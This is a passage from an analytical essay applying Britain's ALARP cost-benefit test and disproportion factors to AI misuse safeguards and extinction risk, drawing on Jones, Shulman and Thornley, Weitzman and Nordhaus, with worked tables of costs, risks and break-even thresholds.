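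The fall from 23.7% to 1% also shows how quickly a cost-benefit result can go out of date. A company could have refused the first filter after an honest calculation showed that its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and that conclusion could have been wrong a year later. Chemical companies face the same problem, but the price of a relief valve rarely falls by a factor of 24 in a year. An AI developer that refuses a safeguard because of its cost should repeat the calculation for each new model.

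### What Moonshot gave up

Some safeguards reduce a model's capability instead of using more computing power. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

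The model's ordinary coding ability seems to have suffered little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Under HSE's rules, Moonshot could count what it spent on filtering the data and any lost sales to security companies, which use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

The same test scores can imply that the cut removed much of the risk or almost none, depending on whether an attacker can retry. Suppose an attack requires exploiting five separate flaws, and the test scores are the chances of exploiting each one. With one try per flaw, the version with the cyberattack material would complete the attack 61% of the time ($0.905^5$) and the released version 35% of the time ($0.81^5$), so the cut would prevent more than two-fifths of successful attacks. With three independent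 tries per flaw, the success rates would be 99.6% and 96.6%, and the cut would prevent only about 3% of successful attacks. Real attackers can often retry, unless a failed attempt alerts someone.

### Changing the inputs tenfold

When the inputs are this uncertain, the analyst should check which ones could change the decision. The table varies the cut in risk by factors of ten, while holding the other inputs fixed at 100,000 deaths, a price of £2.5 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10.

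| Cut in yearly risk (percentage points) | Benefit a year | New filter: cost ÷ benefit | Old filter: cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.5 billion | 0.04 (required) | 0.95 (required) |
| 0.1 | £250 million | 0.4 (required) | 9.5 (required) |
| 0.01 | £25 million | 4 (required) | 95 (may refuse) |
| 0.001 | £2.5 million | 40 (may refuse) | 948 (may refuse) |

The verdict on the old filter flips at a cut of 0.095 points, so close to the original guess that the calculation can't really settle the matter. The verdict on the new filter flips at 0.004 points, or 1 in 25,000 a year. People can disagree about the risk by a factor of 20 and still agree that the developer should install it. (Break-even analysis starts from that threshold instead of from an estimate.)

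The formula multiplies the death toll by the probability, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect. Using an American price for each death would raise the benefit about fourfold. Lowering the disproportion factor to 1 would let the developer refuse the old filter at 0.1 points but not the new one.

If the estimates of the cut in risk, the death toll and the cost were each wrong by a factor of ten, and all three errors made the safeguard look better than it is, the new filter's true ratio would be 400 instead of 0.4. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, since some would probably cancel out. Combining independent tenfold errors on a logarithmic scale gives a likely error of a factor of about 54 in either direction ($10^{\sqrt{3}}$), which could still raise the ratio to about 22 and reverse the verdict. An analyst this unsure about all three inputs can't be certain of the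 result, even for a cheap safeguard.

### HSE's factor of three

HSE considered this problem for chemical plants, where the uncertainty is much smaller. In a draft checklist that UKOPA preserved, HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, and the company hasn't already used the most pessimistic value, HSE does not consider the result a compelling reason to reject the measure.

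With a disproportion factor of 10 and inputs uncertain by a factor of three, a developer could therefore convincingly refuse a safety measure only if it cost more than 30 times its benefit. For the single developer in the earlier table, whose safeguards avert 42 expected deaths a year, the old filter would cost about 22 times the benefit. That is over the limit of 10 but under 30, so the developer would have to improve its estimate or install the filter. If the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten, the cost would have to exceed 100 times the benefit.

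Applied without limit, this approach would be absurd, because a company would have to spend more on a danger the less anyone knew about it, and the most on a risk that someone had made up. HSE's draft partly avoids this by requiring the company to justify the range as well as the central estimate. For biological misuse, the forecasters' upper quartile of 1% is about three times their median of 0.3%. HSE's factor would therefore be a reasonable starting point for allowing for a risk above the median, although a quarter of forecasters would still think it too small.

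The analyst should also apply this caution only once. Starting with the 1% figure already allows for the danger being worse than expected, so multiplying the limit by three again would count the same doubt twice.

### "Someone else's model would do it anyway"

A developer could accept all these figures and still argue that its safeguard removes no risk, because attackers it blocks will use a different model. Some evidence supports this. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did after the cut. British and American government evaluators had also tested the earlier Kimi K3, and the American standards agency NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can adapt open models in private, beyond any regulator's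 reach.

However, the alternative model may be less capable. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models got to 28.5. An attacker turned away by a leading American developer would have lost a lot of capability by switching to K3. The objection gets stronger as open models improve, and K3.1 Pro solved far more of Moonshot's hacking tasks than K3, which solved 33.3%. A safeguard on a leading model may therefore delay the harm rather than prevent it. If open models caught up after six months, a safeguard worth £250 million a year would be worth £125 million in total, which is still more than the new filter would cost over those six months.

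The analyst can put the objection into the formula. If a share $s$ of the attackers whom the safeguard stops would succeed with another model, then

$$\text{net cut in risk} = \text{cut through this developer's model} \times (1 - s)$$

If 90% of the attackers would succeed elsewhere ($s$ = 90%), the risk reduction falls from 0.1 points to 0.01. The spending limit drops to £250 million, and the developer would still have to install the new filter. It could refuse only if $s$ were above 96%. Some attackers usually would succeed elsewhere, but a cheap safeguard can still be worthwhile for the rest.

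It is also doubtful whether ALARP allows the deduction, because a developer does not control its competitors, just as the railway in HSE's example does not control passengers who switch to driving. But a government that wants to know how many lives a safeguard will save needs the net figure. The analyst should give the figure with and without the deduction, and label each clearly.

The deduction also gives the wrong result when every company makes it. Suppose there are five equally capable developers and an attacker who needs only one model without a filter. A developer that installs a filter removes no risk while any of the others lacks one, so each developer can show that its own filter is worthless. But if all five installed the new filter, they would together spend £500 million a year and, with DNA screening in place, avert harm worth about £530 million, so the filters would pass the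 cost-benefit test even without a disproportion factor.

A regulator could solve this by doing one calculation for the whole industry and requiring every developer to use the filter, much as the experts in the 2025 survey imagined a rule for all frontier models. The rule would not affect models that people have already downloaded, so the regulator would have to subtract the harm attackers could still do with those.

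## Pricing losses with no upper limit

If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, multiplying the deaths by the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) gives a loss of £250 billion, which a rich country could pay. The same calculation for human extinction, the worst result of losing control of AI, gives a sum that nobody could pay. Some economists go further and argue that the expected loss from the worst catastrophes has no upper limit. ALARP compares a cost with a benefit, so it needs a finite value for the benefit.

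### Why the multiplication fails

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. At £2.5 million each, the price of losing all of them is

$$8.2 \text{ billion} \times £2.5 \text{ million} = £20.5 \text{ quadrillion}$$

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The world produces roughly £90 trillion of goods and services a year, so the total equals more than 220 years of world output.

The £2.5 million value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. Nobody offered to pay that much to avoid certain death, and few people have it.

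Multiplying £20.5 quadrillion by the change in risk still works when the change is small, but the figure is meaningless as the price of extinction itself. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. That averts 820 expected deaths, worth £2.05 billion, or 25p for each person alive, which people could afford. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £20.5 billion. But if a measure lowered the chance by a full percentage point, the same calculation would give £25,000 per person, more than twice the average person's share of a year's world output.

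A single worldwide VPF would also be harder to defend if the whole world taxed itself to prevent extinction, because poor people would be paying for their own safety. Adjusting the VPF to average world income, about a quarter of Britain's, would cut the total to roughly £5 quadrillion, still more than 50 years of world output.

None of this covers a loss of control that leaves people alive but permanently unable to run their own affairs. The VPF is a value per death prevented, so using it would price that loss at zero.

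### What one person would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids pricing the total loss by asking what one person would pay to reduce their own risk. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than average output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is a little over 5% of income a year.

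Jones finds this less strange after Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people it threatened. However, Jones sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income $y$ between consumption $c$ and safety spending $x$. Extinction either happens at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the baseline, or never happens. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

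$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V \quad \text{with} \quad c + x = y$$

Here $u(c)$ is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption, $\delta(x)$ is the chance of extinction after the spending, $V$ is the value of the rest of their life, and $\beta$ discounts the future. The baseline gives no weight to later generations.

Everything then depends on how well money buys safety. If people spend a total of $X$ years' worth of GDP, Jones's assumption amounts to

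$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi(1-\xi)^X\right]$$

The risk with no spending, $\delta_0$, is 1%. The share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, $\varphi$, is one half. Spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction $\xi$ of that removable share, also one half. Nobody has measured $\varphi$ or $\xi$, so Jones tries a wide range of values for each.

With the baseline values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in the 33% where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

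Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, summarises the advice as spending at least 1% of American GDP a year, or more than $310 billion, and more than 20% in some scenarios. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Does the spending pay for itself?

The spending Jones recommends looks much too high given Jones's own value of life. In the model, $10 million is worth 180 years of an average person's consumption. Ten years later, the person has less life left and the value is discounted, so it falls to about 120 years. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is then worth 0.4 years of consumption, or 0.4 years of GDP, since the model treats consumption and GDP as equal. The recommended spending is 1.6 years of GDP. The same calculation for the other cases gives the last two columns of this table.

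| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP a year | Total cost, in years of GDP | Value of the risk removed, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
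| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, the cost is about two to eight times the value. The reason seems to be that the model measures the value of a life in single years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income. Comparing the two directly makes the sacrifice look ten times too small. With the units matched, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the model's optimal spending would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

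Making the cost look ten times smaller has the same effect as applying a disproportion factor of 10, so the ten-year figures are close to what a regulator would demand under ALARP with that factor. But Jones presents them as ordinary cost-benefit results.

Jones's opening calculation doesn't have this problem, because it spreads the $100,000 over 20 years. It gives a ceiling of about 5% of GDP a year for eliminating a 1% risk. How much of that is worth spending depends on $\xi$, and Jones may be too pessimistic about it. In the baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 percentage points. Governments spend very little on AI safety, so the first projects they funded might reduce the risk by far more.

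### The case that counts only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley make that more optimistic assumption in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. It would pay for vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is about 22 times as much risk reduction per dollar as in Jones's baseline.

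They assume that each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. For 330 million people, the programme therefore saves

$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{9} \times 330 \text{ million} \approx 181{,}500 \text{ expected lives}$$

after rounding. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and that all the benefit arrives ten years later. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes even if nobody else counts.

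These assumptions are deliberately harsh on the programme, except for the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking the reader to imagine many versions of our world and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but is not evidence for it. If the true cut were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test on their harshest assumptions.

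Their total is also a poor guide to AI spending, because they budget at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest for pandemics. On its own, the AI work would be worth $10 billion if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. A reduction of that size is much easier to believe than one of 1 in 1,000, so the case for the AI spending is stronger than the case for the whole programme.

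### Several catastrophes at once

Shulman and Thornley put three dangers into one programme, but an analyst who priced each danger separately and added up the results could be badly wrong. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explained why in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so spending the same amount to avert the next is a greater sacrifice. This hardly matters when the expense is a relief valve, but it matters a great deal when averting each catastrophe takes a large share of national income.

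Suppose there are five independent catastrophes, and people would give up 20% of their consumption to avert any one of them. Averting each costs 15% of whatever consumption remains. (These figures are invented.) Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Under Martin and Pindyck's assumptions, and with a common value for how strongly people dislike losses, the amounts $w_i$ that people would pay for each one combine as

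$$\frac{w_{\text{total}}}{1-w_{\text{total}}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}$$

| Catastrophes averted | Most people would pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 55.56% | 55.63% |

People do best by averting two of the five. Averting all five is slightly worse than doing nothing, although every project looked worthwhile alone.

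Martin and Pindyck later added deaths to this framework, using the value of a statistical life, and found that people would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. A government that wants to spend several per cent of GDP on AI risk should therefore consider pandemics and nuclear war in the same calculation. An AI developer deciding whether to spend £100 million on a filter can leave them out, because that sum makes no noticeable difference to how much money the world has left.

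### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion more lives. If each life were valued at £2.5 million, a safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth £25 billion.

Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technology for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much, because the best protections for future people mostly also protect people alive now.

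That argument is about politics and leaves open whether the loss is real. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because the survivors of the second could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Other philosophers reply that a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. But if nobody is worse off for not being born, it is hard to explain what is wrong with creating someone whose life will be nothing but suffering.

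Public opinion on how bad extinction would be depends on how researchers ask. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

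The VPF can't value future lives, because people who don't exist have no willingness to pay. Shulman and Thornley suggest measuring what living people would pay on their behalf. If each American gave $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which a few survivors could restart civilisation. But these answers might be as insensitive to scope as those about the birds. People might offer $5 whether the future holds a billion people or a million billion.

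The main estimate in an ALARP test should count deaths among people alive now and people who will be born whatever the developer does. The 1974 Act protects "persons", and it would be a stretch to include people who will never exist. A developer can show other future generations on a separate line.

### How much the discount rate decides

Even an analyst who counts future generations must decide how much to discount them. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for ever and each counted as one life, then at a discount rate of 3% all the births to come would add up to

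$$\frac{130 \text{ million}}{0.03} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

lives, about half as many as are alive today. At 0.1% they would add up to 130 billion. At zero the sum has no limit. The discount rate therefore decides whether future generations add half as much again to the loss or make everyone alive today a rounding error.

Economists usually build the rate from two parts:

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

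The first, $\rho$, is pure impatience, the tendency to care less about something merely because it comes later. The second allows for growth. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, later generations will be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. The number $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

The growth term is a good reason to discount future money, but not future lives, and that reason disappears if a catastrophe leaves later generations poorer. Impatience is reasonable when one person chooses between spending now and saving for later, but it is much harder to defend when someone else has to wait. At the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley use as their harshest case, one death today would count as much as about 750,000 deaths in 200 years. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics set $\rho$ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity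 would no longer exist. That chance seems the best reason to discount future lives at all, although using it makes the answer depend on the risk the analyst is trying to price.

### The dismal theorem

The climate economist Martin Weitzman thought this dispute about discounting might matter less than the problem of pricing very rare, very large disasters. Suppose a £1 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster only five times less likely. The expected losses are £10 million from the first size, £20 million from the next, £40 million from the one after, and so on. The total therefore grows without limit as rarer disasters are included. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

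Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this situation is hard to avoid when people know little about the worst outcomes. In the model, consumption is 1 today and $C$ in the future, and $Y$ is the natural logarithm of $C$. An extra pound is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to people in the future, compared with 1 today. If $\eta$ is 2, a common estimate, people who have lost half their consumption value the pound four times as much as people today do, and those who have lost 99% value it 10,000 times as much.

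The amount people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future is then

$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

where $f(y)$ describes how likely each outcome is. If $f$ is the familiar bell curve and its spread is known, the answer is finite, because the probability of a terrible outcome shrinks faster than its badness grows.

But researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be wider than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into one with fatter tails. The chance of a disaster now shrinks as a power of its size, while the term $e^{-\eta y}$ still grows exponentially as consumption falls towards zero. The term grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the integral is infinite. More data would make the middle of the curve more accurate, but no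 finite amount would remove the fat tails, because by definition hardly any of the data are about extreme disasters.

Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, and links the floor to the value of life. Let $\lambda$ be the value of a life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 100 for an ordinary person. The floor is

$$D(\lambda) = \left[1+(\eta-1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

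With $\eta$ at 2 and $\lambda$ at 100, people die when consumption falls to about 1% of today's level. Weitzman's dismal theorem is that the answer still grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises:

$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty} E[M \mid \lambda] = +\infty$$

A finite value of life therefore gives a finite answer, but one that depends heavily on the value chosen. Weitzman thought that $\lambda$ should probably be much higher than 100 for the end of civilisation, but he had no way to measure it.

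The same assumptions also repair the multiplication that failed for 8.2 billion people. With $\eta$ at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability $q$ of the catastrophe works out as

$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

For a very small $q$, this is almost the same as multiplying the risk by the value of life. As $q$ grows, the share of consumption people would give up gets closer to 100% but never passes it. For a risk of 0.5%, they would give up 33% if $\lambda$ is 100, and 83% if it is 1,000. Plain multiplication would give 50% and an impossible 500%.

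Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change, but considered climate change the most worrying. He compared them by how much people know about the tail of each risk. Astronomers have counted asteroids and past collisions, so they can say that a huge impact is very unlikely. Evolution has tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason to doubt that a genetically modified crop would overrun the wild. Loss of control over AI has no record of past cases and no settled theory that limits the damage, so by Weitzman's test it now looks more like climate change than asteroids.

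### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that the theorem often applies. He argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that it holds only under limited conditions, and he set out those conditions in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

A fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite answer. Suppose the likelihood of very low consumption shrinks in proportion to $c^k$ as consumption $c$ approaches zero. Then Weitzman's integral stays finite as long as

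$$\eta < 1 + k$$

To estimate $k$, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including those caused by wars and revolutions. The estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If $k$ is 3, $\eta$ must be at least 4 for the answer to be infinite, and most economists put $\eta$ well below 4.

This is decent evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about extinction, because a country whose economy collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, and it has survivors who can record the losses. Nordhaus also left the question open, and named "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify paying attention to extreme events.

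Nordhaus also objected to treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's utility function, which has no floor, it would be worth spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 100 billion billion. No society behaves like that, so Nordhaus would treat extinction as an extremely large but finite loss.

The 2010 paper's further point, that a cost-benefit test depends on what a policy changes, is more useful for ALARP. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they don't affect which defence to buy, however terrible they would be. Similarly, an AI developer should count only the part of the tail that its safeguard removes. A filter that stops criminals from getting help with a cyberattack does nothing about a model that escapes human control, so the infinite loss, if there is one, does not belong in that filter's calculation.

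Weitzman answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of utility function. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's recommendations also depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. Weitzman had already argued in the original paper that replacing infinity with a large finite number doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on where the analyst sets the limit.

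Nordhaus seems right that an infinite loss comes from particular assumptions that an analyst can reasonably reject. But an analyst who rejects them still has to choose a limit on the loss, and for extinction there is hardly any evidence to base that choice on.

### Can ALARP cope with an infinite loss?

Feakins and colleagues run into this problem when they apply safety engineering to frontier AI. They observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases the difficulty by letting the developer stop adding safety measures once the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

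Putting an infinite loss into the formula gives the opposite result. For any measure with a finite cost that removes some risk,

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{risk removed} \times \infty} = 0$$

If extinction is priced as an infinite loss, the ratio of any finite cost to the benefit of making extinction less likely is zero. That is below every disproportion factor, so the developer could never refuse a measure because of its cost. It would have to spend £1 trillion to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and then look for the next measure. It would also have to cancel the model if doing so lowered the risk at all.

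An infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose between measures. A £1 million test that removes 1% of the risk and a £1 billion test that removes a millionth of it both have infinite benefits, so the formula scores them as equally good. If the model might also help to prevent extinction, for instance by speeding up vaccines against an engineered virus, an analyst who counted that benefit would have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no defined result.

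When a developer decides that a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate, it has therefore already put a finite value on extinction. Suppose it refuses a £100 million safeguard that would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion, and uses a disproportion factor of 10. The refusal is consistent only if it values extinction below

$$\frac{£100 \text{ million}}{10 \times 0.000000001} = £10 \text{ quadrillion}$$

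That is about £1.2 million for each person alive, roughly half HSE's price for a single death at work. At HSE's price, the developer should have bought the safeguard.

The bound has to come from outside ALARP. For a small change in risk, the most defensible bound is the VPF multiplied by the number of people alive, which counts extinction as only 8.2 billion deaths. For a large change, the bound is lower because it depends on what people can afford, as in the formula for $w$. Both bounds leave out future generations, so the true loss may be greater. A regulator that thinks so could cap the probability of extinction directly, without pricing it. Feakins and colleagues are right that safety engineers accept some remaining risk in every industry, but engineers can do so because even the worst accident at a refinery or a nuclear plant has a finite cost.

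## Deciding when the price is uncertain or missing

An ALARP calculation produces a ratio of cost to benefit, and someone then has to decide whether that ratio is too high. Most of the examples so far have used a disproportion factor of 10 as the limit, which comes from rules of thumb for nuclear plants, chemical sites and pipelines. An analyst can apply the factor only with a price for the harm and an estimate of how much risk the safeguard removes. A developer that lacks one of these can work out what the missing number would have to be for the ratio to equal the factor, and a regulator can limit some risks without pricing them.

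### Choosing the disproportion factor

HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A measure that protects workers may have to cost more than 3 times its benefit before the company can refuse it. For members of the public the factor is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. Inspectors of hazardous industrial sites use similar figures. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and HSE expects a judgement in each case.

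Victims of AI misuse would mostly be members of the public, so their factor should be between 2 and 10, but whether their risk is "high" depends on how you measure it. The biology experts' median forecast in the 2025 survey was a 0.3% yearly chance of a major epidemic. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and everyone in the world were equally exposed, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 27 million a year. HSE treats risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, which suggests a factor of 2. But HSE also tells duty-holders to consider the extent and severity of major accidents, which suggests 10.

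Pipeline operators have the same problem on a smaller scale. UKOPA says the risk to any one person near a pipeline is rarely an issue on its own, and the chance of many casualties matters more. It recommends a disproportion factor of 10 unless a company has already established its own. In Ireland, the energy regulator doesn't let a company refuse a measure that costs less than twice its benefit, and expects a robust justification for refusing one that costs between two and 10 times its benefit. An AI developer could sensibly adopt the Irish rule for mass-casualty misuse, because it makes 10 the default and requires the company to justify a lower factor.

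### Four pipeline examples

UKOPA uses two fictional pipelines, one in a suburb and one in the countryside, to show how to reach a verdict. The operator divides each measure's yearly cost by the number of casualties it would avert, then divides the result by the £2.5 million value of preventing a fatality (VPF).

| Measure | Cost a year | Expected casualties averted a year | Cost ÷ benefit | Verdict |
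|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb: extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | 4.1 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Suburb: protective slabs over the pipe | £3,125 | 0.000364 | 3.4 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Countryside: protective slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | 10.1 | Borderline |
| Countryside: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | 24.9 | Grossly disproportionate |

For the borderline case, UKOPA tells the operator to check that every assumption is adequate and errs towards safety. If every assumption passes, the operator may decide not to install the slabs.

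The result also depends on how the operator spreads the cost over time. UKOPA divides the £375,000 cost of the rural slabs evenly over 40 years. If the operator instead paid it all at the start and discounted the benefits at HSE's effective rate of 1.5%, the ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 10.1 to about 13.6. UKOPA's shortcut therefore favours safety, and a developer that copies it should say so.

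The table also compares each measure with doing nothing, which can hide the extra cost of moving from one measure to a better one. The thicker rural pipe averts only slightly more harm than the slabs but costs £15,625 a year more, nearly 200 times the value of the extra safety. In the suburb, choosing slabs instead of patrols costs only £425 a year more, or 1.7 times the value of the extra safety. A developer choosing between a filter and a more elaborate one should also compare the extra cost with the extra safety, because a strong case for the first filter can make the second look worthwhile even when the upgrade is not.

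### Reconciling the factor with ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Economists object to all these factors because a company could have to spend £25 million to prevent a death when preventing it is worth £2.5 million. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

One possible reconciliation is that people in greater danger value safety more. Economists do predict this, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. If a person's chance of dying is $p$, the value of a further small reduction in risk rises by a factor of

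$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At HSE's limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, that is an increase of only 0.1%, which is too small to explain a factor of 2, let alone 10.

A better explanation is that analysts price only some of the benefits. If they price only a third of what a measure achieves, a factor of 3 restores the full benefit, and the ALARP test gives the same answer as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis with complete information. On this view, the factor should shrink as analysts learn to price more of the harm.

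The factor can also reflect fairness. A company that leaves out a safeguard keeps the savings while strangers bear the risk, so a regulator may reasonably give the strangers' losses more weight. This reason would hold even if every estimate were perfect, and it is the stronger reason in the case of AI misuse, where most of the people at risk have no say in the decision. But choosing a weight of 2 rather than 10 is a moral judgement that surveys of willingness to pay cannot settle.

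### Can a larger factor cover unpriced harm?

A factor of 3 may make up for some missing benefits, but a factor of 20 or 50 could cover unpriced harms, such as damage to trust or elections, only if they rise and fall with the priced harm. A cyberattack on a hospital roughly meets that condition, because an attack that kills more patients probably also frightens more people.

Raising the disproportion factor fails to account for harm to an election when most of that harm has no price. Suppose a safeguard against fake recordings has priced benefits of only £10,000 a year, mostly police time, while a hospital safeguard has priced benefits of £1 million. Raising the factor from 10 to 20 increases the spending limit by £10 million for the hospital and £100,000 for the election. Nearly all the extra protection goes to the harm that the analyst could already price. If the election safeguard had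 no priced benefits, its spending limit would be zero whatever the factor.

A larger factor also hides the reason for the decision. A reader who sees a factor of 50 can't tell whether the developer was worried about elections, uncertain about the death toll or unusually cautious. The developer should use the same factor for every safeguard and show each unpriced harm separately.

### Working backwards from the cost

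Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a measure and asks how much risk it would have to remove to be worth buying:

$$\text{risk the measure must remove} = \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{disproportion factor} \times \text{loss}}$$

The analyst still needs a rough idea of the loss, but can leave the probability blank and then ask whether the answer is believable.

Two RAND studies apply this reasoning to AI. In 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger examined prevention, mitigation and response in a report that RAND describes as exploring "what must be true" for the benefits to justify the costs. A 2026 study, summarised on the discussion site Society Speaks, used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions.

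The following table applies the method to a research programme costing $10 billion. The blackout loss is the low estimate from the Lloyd's scenario of an attack on the American power grid, and the last two losses use the American price of $14.2 million per death. The programme is public spending, so the table uses no disproportion factor.

| Incident | Loss | What the programme must prevent to break even |
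|---|---|---|
| Business disruption | $10 million | 1,000 incidents |
| Large cyberattack | $1 billion | 10 incidents |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States | $243 billion | A 1 in 24 chance of one |
| Epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $1.42 trillion | A 1 in 142 chance of one |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $4,800 trillion | A 1 in 480,000 chance |

Comparing these thresholds with a forecast shows how demanding they are. The experts' median forecast for a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. A programme that prevented only such epidemics, and whose effects lasted ten years, would have to eliminate nearly a quarter of that risk, which is a lot to expect from research. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's central case, eliminating about 1% of the risk would be enough.

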